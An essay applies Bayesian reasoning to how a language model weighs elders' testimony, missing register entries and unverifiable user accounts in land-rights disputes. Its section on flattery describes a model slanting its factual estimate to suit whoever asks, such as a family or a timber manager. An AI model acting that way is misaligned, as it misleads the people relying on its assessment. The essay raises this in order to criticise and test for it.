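A model confuses these questions if a user asks who used to farm a valley and it replies that the land belongs to the state. It makes the opposite mistake if it tells a family that they own the land because their history is convincing. That could be just as harmful, because the family might then refuse a settlement or miss a deadline for filing a claim. The word "encroacher", which Indian forest departments use in their lists, combines two of the questions, because it means both that somebody is on the land and that they have no right to be there. Anthropic tells Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible, so "occupier" would be better until the claim is decided.

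On moral questions, OpenAI generally wants its model to present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, except on fundamental violations of human rights. Anthropic lists the rule of law, fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude must weigh, but does not rank them. Both approaches allow a model to state the history firmly and the law precisely while saying little about what the state ought to do.

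### How much a missing entry counts

The calculation that follows concerns only what happened. Suppose that an elder says a village used a certain valley before the state took control of it, and the land register does not mention any such use. The rule for updating odds on evidence is known as Bayes' rule. If the testimony and the gap in the register are independent, it combines them like this:

odds after = odds before × ratio for the testimony × ratio for the missing entry

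Both ratios are likelihood ratios. To turn the final odds into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Suppose the starting odds are even (1), and that elders give an account like this in 80 of every 100 cases where it is true and in 20 of every 100 where it is false, a ratio of 4. Suppose also that the office never registers a false claim, so a valley that the village did not use never has an entry. A valley that it did use has no entry only if the office missed it, so the ratio for the missing entry is the share of true uses that the office misses.

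If the register captures only 10 per cent of true customary use, it misses 90 per cent, so the ratio is 0.9. The odds are then 1 × 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, a probability of 78 per cent. If the register captures 95 per cent, the ratio is 0.05, the odds are 0.2 and the probability is 17 per cent. If it captures 75 per cent, it exactly offsets the elder's account, leaving the odds even.

These figures rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Offices do register false claims, sometimes for people with influence. If an office registers 10 per cent of true uses and also 10 per cent of false ones, a missing entry is not evidence either way. If only one claim in five is true before anyone looks at the evidence, the village's claim is 47 per cent likely to be true under the careless register, instead of 78 per cent. The ratio of 4 should also change with the subject, because oral accounts seem more reliable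 on places and striking events than on dates and numbers.

Registers capture some kinds of use better than others. The same office might record nearly every house plot and almost no grazing, so a single overall figure would mislead. The share of true uses recorded could be estimated from valleys where other evidence, such as old air photographs, shows who was there, much as statisticians use a follow-up survey to estimate whom a census missed. Often a model will have no such estimate. If it treats shares of 10 per cent and 95 per cent as equally likely, the chance that the office missed a true use is the average of 0.9 and 0.05, or 0.475. The probability that the village's claim is true is then about 66 per cent.

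Sometimes a model can work out the answer from how the office operated. If the form had no space for shared forest, the register could not have recorded it, and the ratio is exactly 1. The official land classes at Rumah Jeffery come close to that case, as do the missing papers of the Windrush generation. A gap in the register is stronger evidence where surveyors visited every valley with instructions to write down who used it. An entry that names another owner is a positive claim, so it needs its own ratio.

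### Three elders and one teacher

More witnesses can outweigh even a thorough register. Three independent accounts, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 64, which makes the village's probability 98 per cent with the careless register and 76 per cent with the thorough one.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each elder would have reached the account separately. Given what the first elder said, the second elder's ratio should be the probability that they agree if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. If both learned the story from the same teacher and repeat it faithfully, they will agree whether or not the teacher was right, so the second ratio is 1. Their agreement is good evidence that the teacher told the story, but no further evidence that the story is true.

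Most real cases fall in between. Elders of one village may share a teacher and also have their own memories. Suppose each further elder confirms the account in 90 of 100 cases where it is true and in 60 of 100 where it is false. Each confirmation then multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so the three accounts together have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9.

| Accounts | Combined ratio | Register captures 10% of true use | Register captures 95% of true use |
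|---|---|---|---|
| One elder | 4 | 78% | 17% |
| Three who repeat one teacher | 4 | 78% | 17% |
| Three who share some knowledge | 9 | 89% | 31% |
| Three independent elders | 64 | 98% | 76% |

Official papers can also share an origin, as the eviction notice at Rumah Jeffery and the timber company's complaint apparently did. A model that counted these as two pieces of evidence would make the same error as one that counted three pupils as three witnesses. Schuster and colleagues found that models readily make this error with plain copies, so a developer has reason to train them to check where each account came from.

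### A speaker whom the model cannot verify

The most practical objection is that a model never meets the elder and has only a user's word that the elder exists. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't verify what people tell it about themselves, but adds that unverified reasons can still make an innocent or malicious reading of a request more likely. That passage concerns people's motives for asking, but the same logic applies to testimony. An unverified account deserves less weight than one given under questioning, but it usually deserves some.

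The more users would invent an account, the less the testimony counts as evidence. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 users come from villages that did use the land and 1,000 from villages that did not, and a quarter of each group would invent a supportive elder. The other 750 in each group honestly pass on what an elder told them. Among users with true claims, 600 have a genuine supportive account and 250 invent one, making 850. Among users with false claims, 150 have a genuine supportive account and 250 invent one, making 400. The ratio for the testimony falls from 4 to about 2.1, and with the careless register the village's probability falls from 78 to 66 per cent.

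The loss is much greater when one user reports several elders, because someone willing to invent one can just as easily invent three. Under the same assumptions, the combined ratio for three otherwise independent accounts falls from 64 to about 2.5, and with the thorough register, the probability falls from 76 per cent to 11. The user is a shared origin for the accounts, like the teacher. A court or village committee avoids this by hearing each elder separately. A model cannot do that, but it can tell the user that separate statements, which others could check, would make the case far stronger.

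The objection applies to documents as well. A user can misquote a register or forge an extract from it, and the model receives only text. With a document, though, somebody else can usually ask the office for a copy, so the model can recommend doing so. It can also make its conclusion conditional, for example by writing that the claim is probably true if the elder saw the fields being cleared.

Models that automatically believed every elder would encourage people to invent elders. But as invention becomes more common, the ratio falls, and it is only 1.5 if half of all users would make up an account. A model that adjusted for this would give fabricators less and less to gain, though it would also give honest claimants less credit. Courts' questions about who taught a witness, and whether that person saw the event, can help here. But because a language model can invent a lineage of teachers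 in seconds, the questions help only if the answers lead to something checkable, such as a burial ground on a hillside.

The risk also depends on what the user wants to do with the answer. Helping a family file a claim that a committee will examine does little harm if the family is lying, but declaring that a neighbour has no right to a field could do a lot of harm.

### Flattery and false balance

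A model meant to respect oral knowledge may end up agreeing with whoever describes it. One way to check for this is to change who is asking. If the timber company's manager pastes in the same elder's account and the same page of the register, the model should reach the same estimate of whether anyone farmed the valley. If the estimate changes, the model has slanted it to suit at least one of them. The practical advice may differ, since the manager needs to know about consultation and the family needs to know about deadlines.

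Developers could overcorrect for flattery. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Such a rule helps prevent flattery, but a model could misapply it by treating a claim as unsupported merely because no document backs it. Testimony is also support, and its strength depends on how much more likely people would be to give it if the claim were true than if it were false.

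Even-handedness creates a different problem, which is false balance. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. A land dispute seems to call for this, so a model would naturally write that elders remember grazing there while the department has no record of it. The attribution is honest, and readers need it to judge the sources for themselves. But the same sentence would fit a claim that is 98 per cent likely to be true and one that is only 17 per cent likely. A model that stops there gives equal standing to a weak claim and a careful register, or to a strong claim and a careless register.

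Models can fix this by adding where each source's information came from, what the missing entry means and which account the evidence favours. OpenAI prefers ordinary words to percentages unless the user asks for numbers, and ordinary words are enough here. In a district where surveyors never wrote down grazing, the model could say that an elder recalls herding animals in the valley, that grazing would be missing from the register whether or not it happened, and that the account is probably right. Where surveyors recorded grazing in nearly every neighbouring valley, the model should say that they would probably have recorded it in this one too, so one elder's word leaves the claim doubtful. The family would then know that they need other witnesses, preferably ones who did not learn the story from the same person.
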